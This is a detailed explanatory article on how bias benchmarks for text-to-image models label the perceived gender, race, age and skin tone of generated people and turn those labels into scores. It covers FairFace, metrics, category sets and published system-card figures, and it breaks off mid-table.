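# How text-to-image bias benchmarks assign demographic labels to generated people

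## How does a bias benchmark turn generated pictures into a score?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. A prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, race or age, so the model has to fill them in. Over many pictures, these details follow a pattern. For most professions, Stable Diffusion, DALL·E and other widely used models produce men more often than women. A bias benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and a procedure for measuring that pattern. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models or to check whether an attempt to reduce bias has worked.

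Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in their survey *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation*, distinguish two kinds of bias. Context-to-gender bias occurs when a prompt without gender words fails to give women and men equal probability. Gender-to-context bias occurs when adding "woman" or "man" to a prompt changes the background, clothes or objects in the picture. It can be measured without demographic labels because the prompt already states the gender. To measure context-to-gender bias, a benchmark has to label every picture, and that labeling can go wrong in many ways.

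### The four steps

Benchmarks for context-to-gender bias mostly work the same way. Researchers write prompts, generate several images for each one, label the person in each image, and compute a score from the labels. For example, in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the prompt "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer" when they compared seven automatic labeling tools with human judgment.

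A neutral prompt asks for a person without stating the attribute being measured. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 of these, covering professions, personality traits, activities, objects and places. They excluded gendered words such as "actress" and added "one real" to discourage crowds and stick figures. Neutral prompts are harder to write in some languages than in English. The ordinary German word for a doctor is grammatically masculine, so *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) also uses prompts that describe the work instead of giving the job title.

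The benchmark then generates several images from each prompt. Each image starts from a different random seed, a number that sets the randomness in the generation, so the same prompt gives a different lawyer each time. Lyu and colleagues made 20 images per prompt with each of three models, 6,000 in all. Friedrich and colleagues made 100 per prompt. One image isn't enough to judge a single prompt, because one lawyer is either a man or a woman, so the result looks completely skewed whatever the model's tendencies. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), bias values from two single seeds correlated at only 0.62, while the mean of three seeds had a reliability of 0.83.

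Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated eight images per prompt for *BiasIG* and reported that cutting to one made almost no difference, with a variance of 0.97%. This need not contradict the previous point, because their benchmark has 47,040 prompts, and an average over that many can be steady even when the value for any one prompt is mostly luck.

A labeler then assigns the labels. It may be a face classifier, a vision-language model (a model that handles both pictures and text) or a human rater. It chooses from a category set, the list of labels allowed for one attribute, such as "woman" and "man" for gender. Some pictures get no usable label, and most benchmarks leave these unlabeled images out of the counts. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, human annotators could not determine a gender for 12.48% of the pictures, because the person had turned away, several people appeared, or nobody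 did.

Suppose the benchmark labels 16 of the 20 lawyers as men and 4 as women. The last step turns those counts into a bias score, which measures how far the labels are from a chosen target.

### What the label records

The label a benchmark assigns to a generated person records a perceived attribute, which is the gender, race, age or skin tone that an observer or a model reads from the image. A researcher could ask a real lawyer in a photograph for their stated identity, meaning what they report about themselves, but a generated lawyer has no gender identity, ancestry or date of birth to report. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) points out that synthesized individuals have no internal identities, so a study can only measure how they present.

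In *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022) also used "gender" to mean expression through clothing, hair, mannerisms and makeup, and "skin color" to mean the color that others perceive. Wan and colleagues go further and hold that race and ethnicity can never be inferred from an image. Many benchmarks still publish race figures, which make sense only as counts of perceived race.

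There is no hidden fact about the generated lawyer for a label to match, so an accuracy figure usually measures agreement with human raters who looked at the same pictures. Researchers often present the comparison as a confusion matrix, a table showing how often each reference category received each label. The reference, or "true", category is normally the human raters' answer.

Raw agreement flatters a labeler when most pictures show the same group, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The formula is

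κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of images on which two labelers agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck, given how often each one uses each label. Say two raters each label 80 of 100 pictures "man" and agree on 90 pictures. Luck alone gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. A value of 1 is full agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two annotators who labeled the pictures for Lyu and colleagues reached 0.86.

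### The labeling methods

The two surveys cover much the same ground. Wan and colleagues reviewed 36 papers and found that most of them classify the people in the pictures and then compare group shares. The methods are these:

- A face classifier is a model trained on labeled face photographs that outputs a gender, race or age category for a cropped face. The usual choice is FairFace, the name of both a face dataset with seven race categories and the classifier trained on it.
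- CLIP labeling uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, and gives each picture the label whose description scores highest, for instance "a photo of a male" against "a photo of a female".
- A variant compares the generated picture with reference pictures that already carry labels, and takes the label of the closest group.
- Visual question answering (VQA) puts a question such as "What is the gender of the person?" to a vision-language model and reads the label from the answer.
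- Skin-tone measurement estimates a tone from the pixels of the skin and places it on a scale.
- Human raters look at the picture and choose.

The survey by Wan and colleagues groups CLIP with classifiers such as FairFace, while the one by Wu and colleagues groups it with methods that use the whole image. The second grouping seems more useful because a face classifier works from a cropped face, whereas CLIP's label can also depend on the rest of the picture, such as a suit or an office in the background.

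A few studies don't label the people in the pictures. They use CLIP to convert the pictures into numerical representations, then measure how close those of scientists, for example, are to those generated from prompts about men or women. The result is a measure of association rather than a count of people.

### From 16 men and 4 women to a number

The simplest score takes the number of images labeled as men, m, and the number labeled as women, f, and computes

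|m − f| / (m + f)

For the lawyers this is 12 / 20 = 0.6. A score of 0 means equal numbers of men and women, and 1 means that every image got the same label. Lyu and colleagues compute the score for each prompt and average the results. Without the absolute value bars, the score would be +0.6 here and −0.6 for 4 men and 16 women, so its sign would show which group is larger.

The measure is credited to Bansal and colleagues, but their formula adds up the gaps over all prompts and divides by the total number of usable images, instead of averaging by prompt. A prompt with many unlabeled images therefore counts for less. If one prompt gives 20 men and another gives 5 men, 5 women and 10 unlabeled images, averaging by prompt gives 0.5, while dividing the totals gives 20 / 30, or 0.67. The two methods give the same score whenever every prompt has the same number of usable images.

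Friedrich and colleagues use the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between one gender's share and 0.5. For the lawyers, this gives |0.8 − 0.5| = 0.3. With two categories, the result is always half the difference score, so readers comparing scores across papers have to check which measure each paper uses.

Normalized Shannon entropy extends easily to more than two categories. If p_k is the share of images with label k, and the category set has K labels, then

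H = −Σ p_k log p_k / log K

Normalized entropy is 1 when all labels have equal shares and 0 when every picture gets the same label. If 80% of pictures of lawyers get one label and 20% get the other, it is 0.72. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) subtracts normalized entropy from 1 so that a higher score means the labels are more concentrated, which gives 0.28 for the same pictures.

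The last family measures distance from a target distribution, which may be equal shares or real-world shares. One version adds up the absolute gaps between each group's share and its target share. If the target is equal shares, the lawyer pictures score 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, the same as their difference score. Luo and colleagues instead treat the generated and target shares as vectors, take the cosine of the angle between them, and rescale it so that 1 is a perfect match.

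The table applies four of these scores to 20 labeled images, with equal shares as the target.

| Men / women | Difference | Mean absolute deviation | Entropy | Rescaled cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 / 8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 / 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 19 / 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| 20 / 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.85 |

Cosine scores can be misleadingly high. A generator that never produces a woman still gets 0.85 in the cosine column. All eight of the unmodified models that Luo and colleagues tested scored between 82 and 90 out of 100. The lowest possible score on their benchmark is different, because their targets are not equal shares and their total also includes race and age, but a score in the eighties still doesn't mean that a model is "more than 80% fair".

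Small samples distort the scores too. An unbiased generator, which in effect flips a coin for each image, will rarely split 20 images exactly 10 and 10. Its expected difference score is about 0.18 with 20 images per prompt and about 0.08 with 100. Friedrich and colleagues account for this by plotting the score that coin flips would produce and comparing each model with that line as well as with zero. Small samples also distort entropy, because they look more concentrated than the distribution they come from. Kolli and colleagues correct for this by comparing samples of equal size.

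### Averaging over prompts, or pooling

The same labeled pictures can score at opposite ends of the scale, depending on whether a benchmark pools the prompts before scoring them. In Lyu and colleagues' data, all three models produced only men for the CEO prompt and only women for the housekeeper prompt. Pooling 20 images from each prompt gives 20 men and 20 women, for a difference score of 0. If the benchmark instead scores each prompt separately and then averages, the result is 1, because each prompt scores 1.

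The effect also appears across whole benchmarks. For Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, an open model, human labelers marked 48.90% of the images as men and 39.15% as women, and left the rest unlabeled. The pooled difference score is 0.11, which looks close to balanced, but the average over prompts was 0.631. The two scores are closer for Stable Diffusion XL, which produced mostly men for most prompts, at 0.68 pooled and 0.752 averaged. Averaging over prompts can't give a lower score than pooling, at least when every prompt has the same number of usable images, because pooling lets a surplus of men for one prompt cancel a surplus of women for another.

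A score averaged over prompts is easy to mistake for one calculated from all the images together. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that its image generator, given prompts about individuals, produced 79% men and 21% women. That split has an entropy of 0.74, but the document reports an entropy of 0.27, probably because OpenAI calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results. This would fit the document's finding that only 46% of prompts produced more than one gender in 20 attempts, which means the entropy was zero for the other 54%. OpenAI's later *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) don't report any demographic shares.

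The pooled and per-prompt calculations can disagree about whether something changed. Kolli and colleagues placed people from 92 occupations in settings unrelated to their work. Across all the visual attributes they recorded, pooled concentration rose by about 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, while concentration within each occupation did not rise. They sensibly publish both figures. The pooled figure describes who appears in the output as a whole, and it shifts with the mix of prompts. The per-prompt figure is the relevant one for stereotypes about particular jobs.

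### Choosing the target

Labeling the images does not determine what share each group should have. Lyu and colleagues cite a Bloomberg analysis in which women made up about 3% of Stable Diffusion's images of judges, against 34% of actual US judges. The gap is 47 percentage points when measured against equal shares and 31 when measured against the labor statistics. A more accurate labeler could correct the 3% figure, but the benchmark's designers would still have to choose which gap to report.

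Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, reviewed how the field makes this choice and found that authors mostly don't justify it, although either target assumes a view of what is fair. They also note that few studies specify how large a gap would be acceptable. Some authors do give reasons. Friedrich and colleagues chose equal shares because a model with users worldwide has no single population to match, and they grant that other targets are valid. Luo and colleagues used global population data for general prompts and US labor statistics for occupations, and call these practical proxies.

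OpenAI writes that its data does not imply a single "correct" balance. It also names higher entropy as a goal for future work on gender, and entropy is highest when the shares are equal.

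## Which attributes do benchmarks record, and in what categories?

A benchmark that counts only men and women can make a generator look fairer than it is. For BiasIG, Luo and colleagues reported how five models depicted "an attractive person". Playground 2.5 came closest to an even gender split, with 65% women, but the labeler classified 97.5% of the people in its images as White and all of them as young. Luo and colleagues also found that attempts to correct one attribute often shifted others, which a benchmark that records only one attribute would not detect.

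*MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark with 1,776 fairness prompts for image generators, also found stronger bias by race and age than by gender. Such comparisons are rough because the number of categories affects the score, and gender usually has two categories while race has four to seven.

Most benchmarks record gender together with race or skin tone, and many add age. *IMPLICIT-Bench*'s comparison of earlier work lists gender and skin tone for DALL-Eval, gender, race and age for HRS-Bench, and gender, skin color and culture for ENTIGEN, the benchmark by Bansal and colleagues. TIBET and OpenBias use a language model to propose which attributes to check, rather than a fixed list. They can therefore find biases that nobody had thought to look for, but the attributes may differ between prompts.

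*IMPLICIT-Bench* starts from written stereotypes of eleven types, including gender, race, religion and disability. Its categories change with the prompt. For a person sprinting on a track, the labeler chooses from "Black person", "White person" and "neither", so an Asian sprinter counts as "neither". Some types, such as sexual orientation, are hardly visible in a picture.

The table below also covers two company reports, OpenAI's 2025 system card and Google's *Imagen 3* (2024), which describes an image generator. *BIGbench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same categories as the same group's later BiasIG. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) use demographic labels to train generators as well as to score them. The *Text-to-Image Representativity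 Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) labels race, and *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) labels skin tone. The table includes two skin-tone scales, the six-type Fitzpatrick scale from dermatology and the ten-tone Monk scale.

| Benchmark or evaluation | Gender | Race | Age | Skin tone | Labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIGbench and BiasIG, by Luo and colleagues | male, female | White, Black, East Asian, South Asian | 0–30, 31–60, 60+ | – | vision-language model trained further on FairFace |
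| HoloFair, by Chen and colleagues | female, male | Asian, Black, Indian, White, Others | 1–29, 30–59, 60+ | – | image classifier built for the benchmark |
| Onoda and colleagues | male, female | White, Black, Asian, Indian, Latino | – | – | CLIP, a vision-language model and FairFace, each scored separately |
| *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* | – | six categories | – | – | DeepFace, an open-source face-analysis library, and human raters |
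| OpenAI, 2025 card | male, female | White, Black, East Asian, Indian, Latino, Middle Eastern, Southeast Asian | – | light, medium, dark, very dark | not named |
| *Imagen 3* | masculine, feminine | – | 0–30, 30+ | Monk 1–3, 4–6, 7–8, 9–10 | unnamed classifiers |
| *Who Defines Fairness?* | – | – | – | Fitzpatrick I–VI, checked against Monk 1–10 | color measurement |
| *IMPLICIT-Bench* | two groups set by the prompt, or neither | two groups set by the prompt, or neither | two groups set by the prompt, or neither | – | two vision-language models |
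| Lyu and colleagues | man, woman | – | – | – | seven automatic tools, compared with human raters |

### Two genders

Every fixed set of gender categories in the table has two options, though the terms differ. BiasIG uses "sex" as the attribute name, and *Imagen 3* uses "masculine" and "feminine" as the categories. The *Imagen 3* terms fit the measurement better, since a labeler sees only how a person presents.

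BIGbench (Luo et al.) gives the fullest defense of using only two gender labels. It argues that appearance often doesn't reveal whether someone belongs to a gender minority, that image generators output only appearance, and that guessing would reinforce stereotypes and produce systematic errors. This is a good reason not to label anyone "non-binary" from a picture, but it applies to the other labels too, because a picture doesn't show that someone identifies as a woman either. If "woman" only means "looks like a woman to the labeler", a benchmark could add "looks androgynous" without guessing at anyone's identity.

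### From seven races to four

OpenAI's card uses FairFace's seven race categories. Other evaluations merge or omit some of them. The next table shows where each FairFace category falls in three smaller sets of categories.

| FairFace | HoloFair | Onoda and colleagues | BiasIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | White | White |
| Black | Black | Black | Black |
| East Asian | Asian | Asian | East Asian |
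| Southeast Asian | Asian | Asian | none of its own |
| Indian | Indian | Indian | South Asian |
| Middle Eastern | Others | none of its own | none of its own |
| Latino | Others | Latino | none of its own |

Luo and colleagues separate East and South Asian people because a combined "Asian" category hides large differences between them. A generator might draw many East Asian people and almost no South Asian people, and the combined total would not show the imbalance. Luo and colleagues leave out Latino because, in their view, it is an ethnicity whose members vary widely in appearance, so a labeler could identify them only by relying on stereotypes.

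Chen and colleagues found similar evidence when they treated Middle Eastern and Latino as separate categories. Human annotators agreed least on those two, and the classifier was substantially less accurate on them. Chen and colleagues merged both into "Others" to avoid systematic errors. A generator can therefore get full credit for "Others" by drawing Latino people and never a Middle Eastern person. They acknowledge this risk, citing work by Scheuerman and others on how image databases construct race and gender.

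Onoda and colleagues use five categories, which include Latino but not Middle Eastern, Indigenous or multiracial. They say they chose these five mostly because earlier studies of image generators used them. They add that the omitted identities also matter, and that their method could include other groups if a reliable score for them existed.

A person who looks Latino is labeled "Latino" in one evaluation and "Others" in another. In BiasIG, the labeler must choose from four groups that don't include Latino, or assign none. The ten annotators who checked the benchmark's labels included one Latino and one Malaysian, who had no obvious place in its categories themselves.

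Dropping a category because its labels are unreliable is reasonable, but the people in it are then labeled as another group or left unlabeled, and either outcome changes the shares of the remaining groups. I expect the effect to be small for a generator that rarely depicts Latino people and large for one that often does. This is unfortunate because the benchmark should detect the second generator's diversity.

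The number of categories also affects how large a share each group gets when all categories are represented equally. White people would make up 14% of the pictures with seven categories, 20% with five and 25% with four. People of East, Southeast and South Asian appearance would together make up 43% with FairFace's seven categories and 40% with HoloFair's five. BiasIG avoids this problem by using population data as its target for race, although someone still has to fit the world's population into its four groups.

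### Age bands

Age categories have a natural order, but their cut-offs vary. Someone who looks 30 is young in BiasIG and middle-aged in HoloFair. *Imagen 3* gives its two bands as 0–30 and 30+, so the same person could fall in either. Luo and colleagues chose their three age stages to match everyday usage.

The number of age bands probably matters more than moving a boundary by a year. With only two bands, a 35-year-old and an 80-year-old count as the same group, so a generator that never draws old people can still get an even split. Three bands make that absence visible, but equal shares are then a strange target. HoloFair scores age by normalized entropy, so a perfect score requires a third of the people to look 60 or older, well above that age group's share of the world's population.

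### Skin tone in place of race

Some researchers prefer to measure skin tone rather than race. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) makes the usual argument that racial categories depend on social context and studies define them inconsistently, whereas skin tone varies continuously and software can measure it. Balestri generated 3,200 images with Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, using four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Over 96% of the people each model generated looked white, so counting race alone makes the models look nearly identical. But Gemini favored female-presenting people, while GPT favored male-presenting people with lighter skin.

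Luo and colleagues take the opposite view in BIGbench. They argue that social distinctions follow race more than skin tone, and that people judge race largely by facial features. An East Asian person may have lighter skin than a European who spends a lot of time in the sun.

Both arguments seem right to me, because each attribute can reveal a bias that the other misses. A generator can fill every light skin-tone category without ever drawing East Asian people, and its race counts can look balanced even if it draws Black people only with medium skin. Recording both attributes takes little extra work once the images exist.

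Benchmarks that record skin tone also need a set of categories. Dermatologists developed the Fitzpatrick scale to describe how skin reacts to sun, mostly in white populations, and Balestri notes that it represents darker skin poorly. *Who Defines Fairness?* still uses it because its types are ordered, researchers know it well, and it works with automatic color measurement. The paper repeats its analysis on the Monk scale and finds the same pattern, a useful check that few of the race-based evaluations match.

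Grouping the tones raises the merging problem again. *Imagen 3* sorts the Monk tones into four groups, with three tones in each of the two lighter groups and two in each of the two darker ones. OpenAI also uses four groups but doesn't state which tones belong to each, so readers can't compare its "light" share with the share in *Imagen 3*'s lightest group.

### How merging changes the score

Suppose a labeler marks 60 of 100 images as White, 20 as Latino, 10 as Black and 10 as Asian. Each row below uses the same images with a different category set.

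| Treatment | Counts | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep four categories | 60, 20, 10, 10 | 0.79 |
| Merge Latino into White | 80, 10, 10 | 0.58 |
| Drop Latino images | 60, 10, 10 | 0.67 |
| Merge Black and Asian | 60, 20, 20 | 0.86 |
| Use seven categories, three of them empty | 60, 20, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0.56 |

Merging a smaller group into the largest one lowers the score because the largest group grows, while merging two small groups can raise it. Adding categories that no image falls into also lowers the score, because the formula divides by the logarithm of the number of categories. Two papers' scores may therefore differ by 0.2 because of their categories rather than their generators.

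The choice of racial categories can change the diversity score for the same images. Onoda and colleagues generated 16 pictures of an underwriter with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and FairFace labeled 11 people White, 4 Latino and 1 Indian. Normalized entropy over their five categories is 0.48. If the labeler had no Latino option and labeled those four people White, the count would be 15 to 1 and normalized entropy over the remaining four categories would be 0.17.

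A benchmark can also count combinations of attributes. A set of 50 pictures of White men and 50 of Black women is balanced by gender and evenly split between White and Black people, but it includes no White women or Black men. To catch such gaps, Onoda and colleagues count the ten combinations of five races and two genders. The 16 underwriters covered only five of these combinations.

Finer categories need more images. A generator with no bias would include all five races in only 86% of 16-image batches, and all ten combinations in only 7%. In a small batch, a missing combination is therefore weak evidence of bias.

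Chen and colleagues score gender, race and age separately, then take the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores' product. A model with entropy scores of 1 for gender, 0.5 for race and 0.1 for age gets 0.37, while an ordinary average would give 0.53. The geometric mean stops gender balance from making up for a near-total absence of older people, but it doesn't detect missing combinations such as White women.

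### OpenAI's published figures

OpenAI's 2025 card compares the image generator in GPT-4o with DALL·E 3. It uses one set of prompts for individuals, such as "a doctor", and another for groups, such as "three construction workers". It also gives the share of prompts that produced more than one category in 20 attempts, shown below as "varied prompts".

| | DALL·E 3, individuals | 4o, individuals | DALL·E 3, groups | 4o, groups |
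|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| Female | 14% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| **Gender entropy** | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| **Varied prompts, gender** | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
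| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Race entropy** | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| **Varied prompts, race** | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Medium skin | 10% | 29% | 9% | 24% |
| Dark skin | 0% | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Skin-tone entropy** | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| **Varied prompts, skin tone** | 61% | 96% | 89% | 100% |

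The card cites FairFace for race and the Monk scale for skin tone, but it doesn't name the labeler or report its accuracy. The FairFace classifier is an obvious guess, but a vision-language model choosing from the same seven categories would fit the card just as well and might give different shares. The card also doesn't explain why DALL·E 3's gender shares for groups add up to 96% when, according to a footnote, OpenAI normalized its figures to 100%.

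OpenAI concludes that 4o is less biased than DALL·E 3 on all its metrics. The entropies support that, but the share of East Asian people fell from 7% to 2% among individuals and from 13% to 4% among people in groups. A single Asian category that included Indian people would show a smaller fall among individuals, from 7% to 4%, because the share of Indian people rose slightly. Luo and colleagues separated East Asian from South Asian to capture this kind of difference.

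The figures also show that race and skin tone aren't interchangeable. Of the people 4o generated, 67% were labeled White but only 59% light-skinned, and 19% were labeled Black but only 12% dark- or very dark-skinned. If both sets of labels cover the same pictures, at least 8% of the people were labeled White but not light-skinned, and at least 7% were labeled Black but not dark- or very dark-skinned.

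The card's race shares also show how merging categories affects real data. For 4o's individuals, they give a pooled entropy of 0.53 with seven categories. (The reported 0.36 is lower, presumably because OpenAI averaged over prompts for race, as it seems to have done for gender.) Under HoloFair's five categories, the same shares give 0.60, which makes the same generator look more diverse.

OpenAI also tested prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which it expects one demographic group and counts variety as an error. DALL·E 3's pictures matched the expected group 92% of the time, and 4o's matched 97%.

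Google published comparable shares in *Imagen 3*. Masculine-looking people fell from 67.3% with Imagen 2 to 62.5% with Imagen 3. The lightest skin-tone group fell from 69.2% to 63.6%, and Monk tones 7–8 rose from 8.1% to 16.7%, but the two darkest tones made up only 1.6%. The younger age band, already the majority, grew from 55.6% to 58.2%. Like OpenAI's 2026 image cards, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) gives no demographic shares, so figures for the companies' newer generators have to come from outside audits such as Balestri's.

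### The objection to fixed categories

Critics object that these sets erase non-binary people and treat race as a fact that anyone can see. On gender, for example, a generator that draws 10 men and 10 women has a difference score of 0, and so does one that draws 8 men, 8 women and 4 people whom the labeler can't classify, because those four are left out of the count. A binary benchmark therefore doesn't measure the second generator's wider range of people. BIGbench goes further and skips any image for which the labeler twice answers "unknown" for sex, on the assumption that the generator failed to draw a human.

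Balestri describes a study by Ghosh and Caliskan, who found that Stable Diffusion's default "person" most resembled a Western man with light skin and least resembled non-binary people and people from outside the West. A benchmark that records only two genders could not have found the result for non-binary people.

Papers that label the same kind of picture use different sets of racial categories, with four in one paper and seven in another. Researchers would be unlikely to need different sets if race were simply visible, so the difference supports Wan and colleagues' position that nobody can infer race from an image.

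The usual defense of perceived categories is that they are needed to detect skewed depiction. Without labels, nobody could show that over 96% of the people in Balestri's images look white. Onoda and colleagues say their labels estimate perceived attributes and are used to test whether underrepresented categories appear more often. They also acknowledge that binary gender excludes non-binary identities. Chen and colleagues call discrete categories reductive and say their classifiers are meant for measuring groups of images, never for profiling individuals.

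I find this reply convincing for large skews, but less so for small groups and people near a boundary between categories. DALL·E 3's 90% White share would stand out under any of the category sets above. But OpenAI's card reports 0% Southeast Asian people for both generators, in both prompt sets. The generators may almost never draw them, or the labeler may classify them as East Asian, and the published shares don't show which.

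Coarse categories are harder to defend when the score becomes a training goal than when it is only a measurement, because they can then influence which people the next generator draws. Chen and colleagues and Onoda and colleagues both reward a generator for spreading its output across their categories. The generator gets no separate reward for drawing a Middle Eastern face under the five categories that Onoda and colleagues use, or for drawing an androgynous face under either set of gender categories.

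## How do face classifiers such as FairFace assign labels?

Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, introduced the FairFace classifier along with the photographs they trained it on.

### From picture to label

A separate program called a face detector first draws a box around each face in the picture, because the classifier can't find faces. Kärkkäinen and Joo used the detector in dlib, an open-source software library. The next step crops each face and aligns it, which means rotating and scaling the picture so that the eyes are always in about the same place. The crop keeps a margin around the face. Kärkkäinen and Joo released their photographs with two margins, and the wider one includes more hair, clothing and background.

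The crop then goes into ResNet-34, a standard image-recognition network with 34 layers. The network produces one score per category: seven for race, two for gender and nine for age. Within each attribute, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the score for category k. The label is the category with the highest probability.

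That last step discards the classifier's uncertainty. If a generated lawyer gets 0.36 for White, 0.34 for Latino and 0.30 for Middle Eastern, the benchmark counts one White lawyer, just as it would at 0.99. A benchmark can set a minimum probability and leave weaker cases unlabeled, as Chen and colleagues do for HoloFair. Without a minimum, a classifier assigns a label to any image it receives. Yamani and Baslyman (2024) use the DeepFace library to label race in their fairness framework. They found that 38 of 570 pictures had no face or one too poor to judge, and that DeepFace had labeled 18 of those 38 White.

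### Where FairFace's labels come from

Most large face datasets before FairFace consisted mainly of light-skinned faces, and classifiers trained on them did worse on other faces. To correct this, Kärkkäinen and Joo gathered 108,501 photographs, mostly openly licensed images from Flickr, with some from Twitter and online newspapers. They first labeled 7,125 random faces to estimate the demographic makeup of the photographs from each country. They then adjusted how many photographs they drew from each country so that White faces would not dominate. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped sampling from the United States and Europe.

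The labels in the FairFace dataset came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Three workers judged the race, gender and age group of each face. If at least two agreed, Kärkkäinen and Joo treated their answer as correct. If all three differed, three new workers judged the face, and the photograph was discarded if they didn't agree either. The labels still contained errors, so Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a model on them, ran it on the same photographs and checked by hand wherever its labels differed from the workers'.

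Kärkkäinen and Joo adapted FairFace's seven race categories from those of the US Census Bureau. They split off Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian because they thought these groups looked clearly distinct. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few examples. They kept Latino as a race, although many people treat it as an ethnicity, on the grounds that it "can be judged from the facial appearance".

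*FairFace* uses two gender categories and nine age bands. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) lists the age bands as 0–2, 3–9, 10–19, then ten-year bands up to 60–69, and 70+. HoloFair's three age groups follow these boundaries, so FairFace's age labels are simple to convert to HoloFair's. BiasIG's first cut-off, between 30 and 31, falls inside FairFace's 30–39 band.

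The race that FairFace treats as correct for each photograph is perceived race, the category that at least two crowd workers chose from a list of seven, sometimes after a second round of labeling. Nobody asked the people in the photographs how they identify. In the 2021 version of their paper, Kärkkäinen and Joo acknowledge the annotators' subjectivity as a potential drawback. This is less of a problem for generated people, because a benchmark can only measure their perceived race. But the classifier still predicts how a particular group of crowd workers would have labeled a face, and a different group might have labeled it differently.

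The labeling rules also affect what "accuracy" means. The dataset excludes faces on which six workers couldn't agree, so any test on FairFace photographs leaves out some of the hardest cases. The manual check covered only labels where the model and the workers differed, so a mistake that both made would have stayed in the dataset.

### Accuracy on real photographs

To test the classifier on pictures from other sources, Kärkkäinen and Joo collected 21,000 faces from tweets, news photographs and images of protests. Crowd workers labeled these as well. The table shows how often the classifier matched the workers' labels, averaged over the three sources.

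| Group | Race correct | Gender correct | Age band correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 92.8% | 96.2% | 52.5% |
| Black | 81.5% | 94.7% | 52.2% |
| East Asian | 76.4% | 90.3% | 59.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 74.2% | 98.5% | 50.0% |
| Indian | 61.1% | 96.1% | 56.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.6% | 91.3% | 56.0% |
| Latino | 24.7% | 97.1% | 54.2% |
| **All faces** | 81.5% | 95.7% | 53.6% |

The 81.5% figure for race is inflated because around 60% of the test faces were White, as inferred from the averages. Weighting the seven groups equally would give 64%.

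The result for Latino faces is hard to reconcile with the argument for having the category. The classifier labels one in four of these faces correctly, while random guessing among the seven categories would get one in seven. If race could be judged from these faces, the classifier should do much better. Chen and colleagues found low agreement among annotators for the same group, which also suggests that this label is hard to judge from a face.

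The classifier correctly labeled only 15.2% of Southeast Asian faces in news photographs and 51.0% in protest images. When Kärkkäinen and Joo merged East and Southeast Asian into one category, average accuracy rose to 88.3%, so most of the errors were confusions between the two. If OpenAI used this classifier, these errors could help explain the 0% Southeast Asian share in its 2025 system card. If 1% of the people a generator drew were Southeast Asian, the measured share would be about 0.4%, which rounds to zero. This estimate ignores other faces wrongly labeled Southeast Asian.

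Gender labels were much more accurate and more consistent, with an overall gap between women and men of less than one percentage point. But the classifier correctly labeled only 87.3% of East Asian men, and labeled about one in eight as women. It was also less accurate for children under ten, at 83.3%.

Accuracy for age looks low because the classifier chooses among nine age bands and has many chances to be off by one. It was 80.1% for children under ten and 42.7% for people aged 30 to 49. Benchmarks that merge the bands avoid many of these errors. Kärkkäinen and Joo reported about 60% accuracy with nine bands on FairFace's validation photographs, which they kept out of training. Chen and colleagues reported 77.7% for the same classifier, presumably with the three bands they used.

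### Fitting seven categories into five

A benchmark whose race categories differ from FairFace's has to convert FairFace's output. Onoda and colleagues used five categories. They added the East Asian and Southeast Asian probabilities together to get one for Asian. None of their categories matches Middle Eastern, so they dropped its probability and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. The next table applies their rule to two made-up faces.

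| | FairFace's probabilities | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
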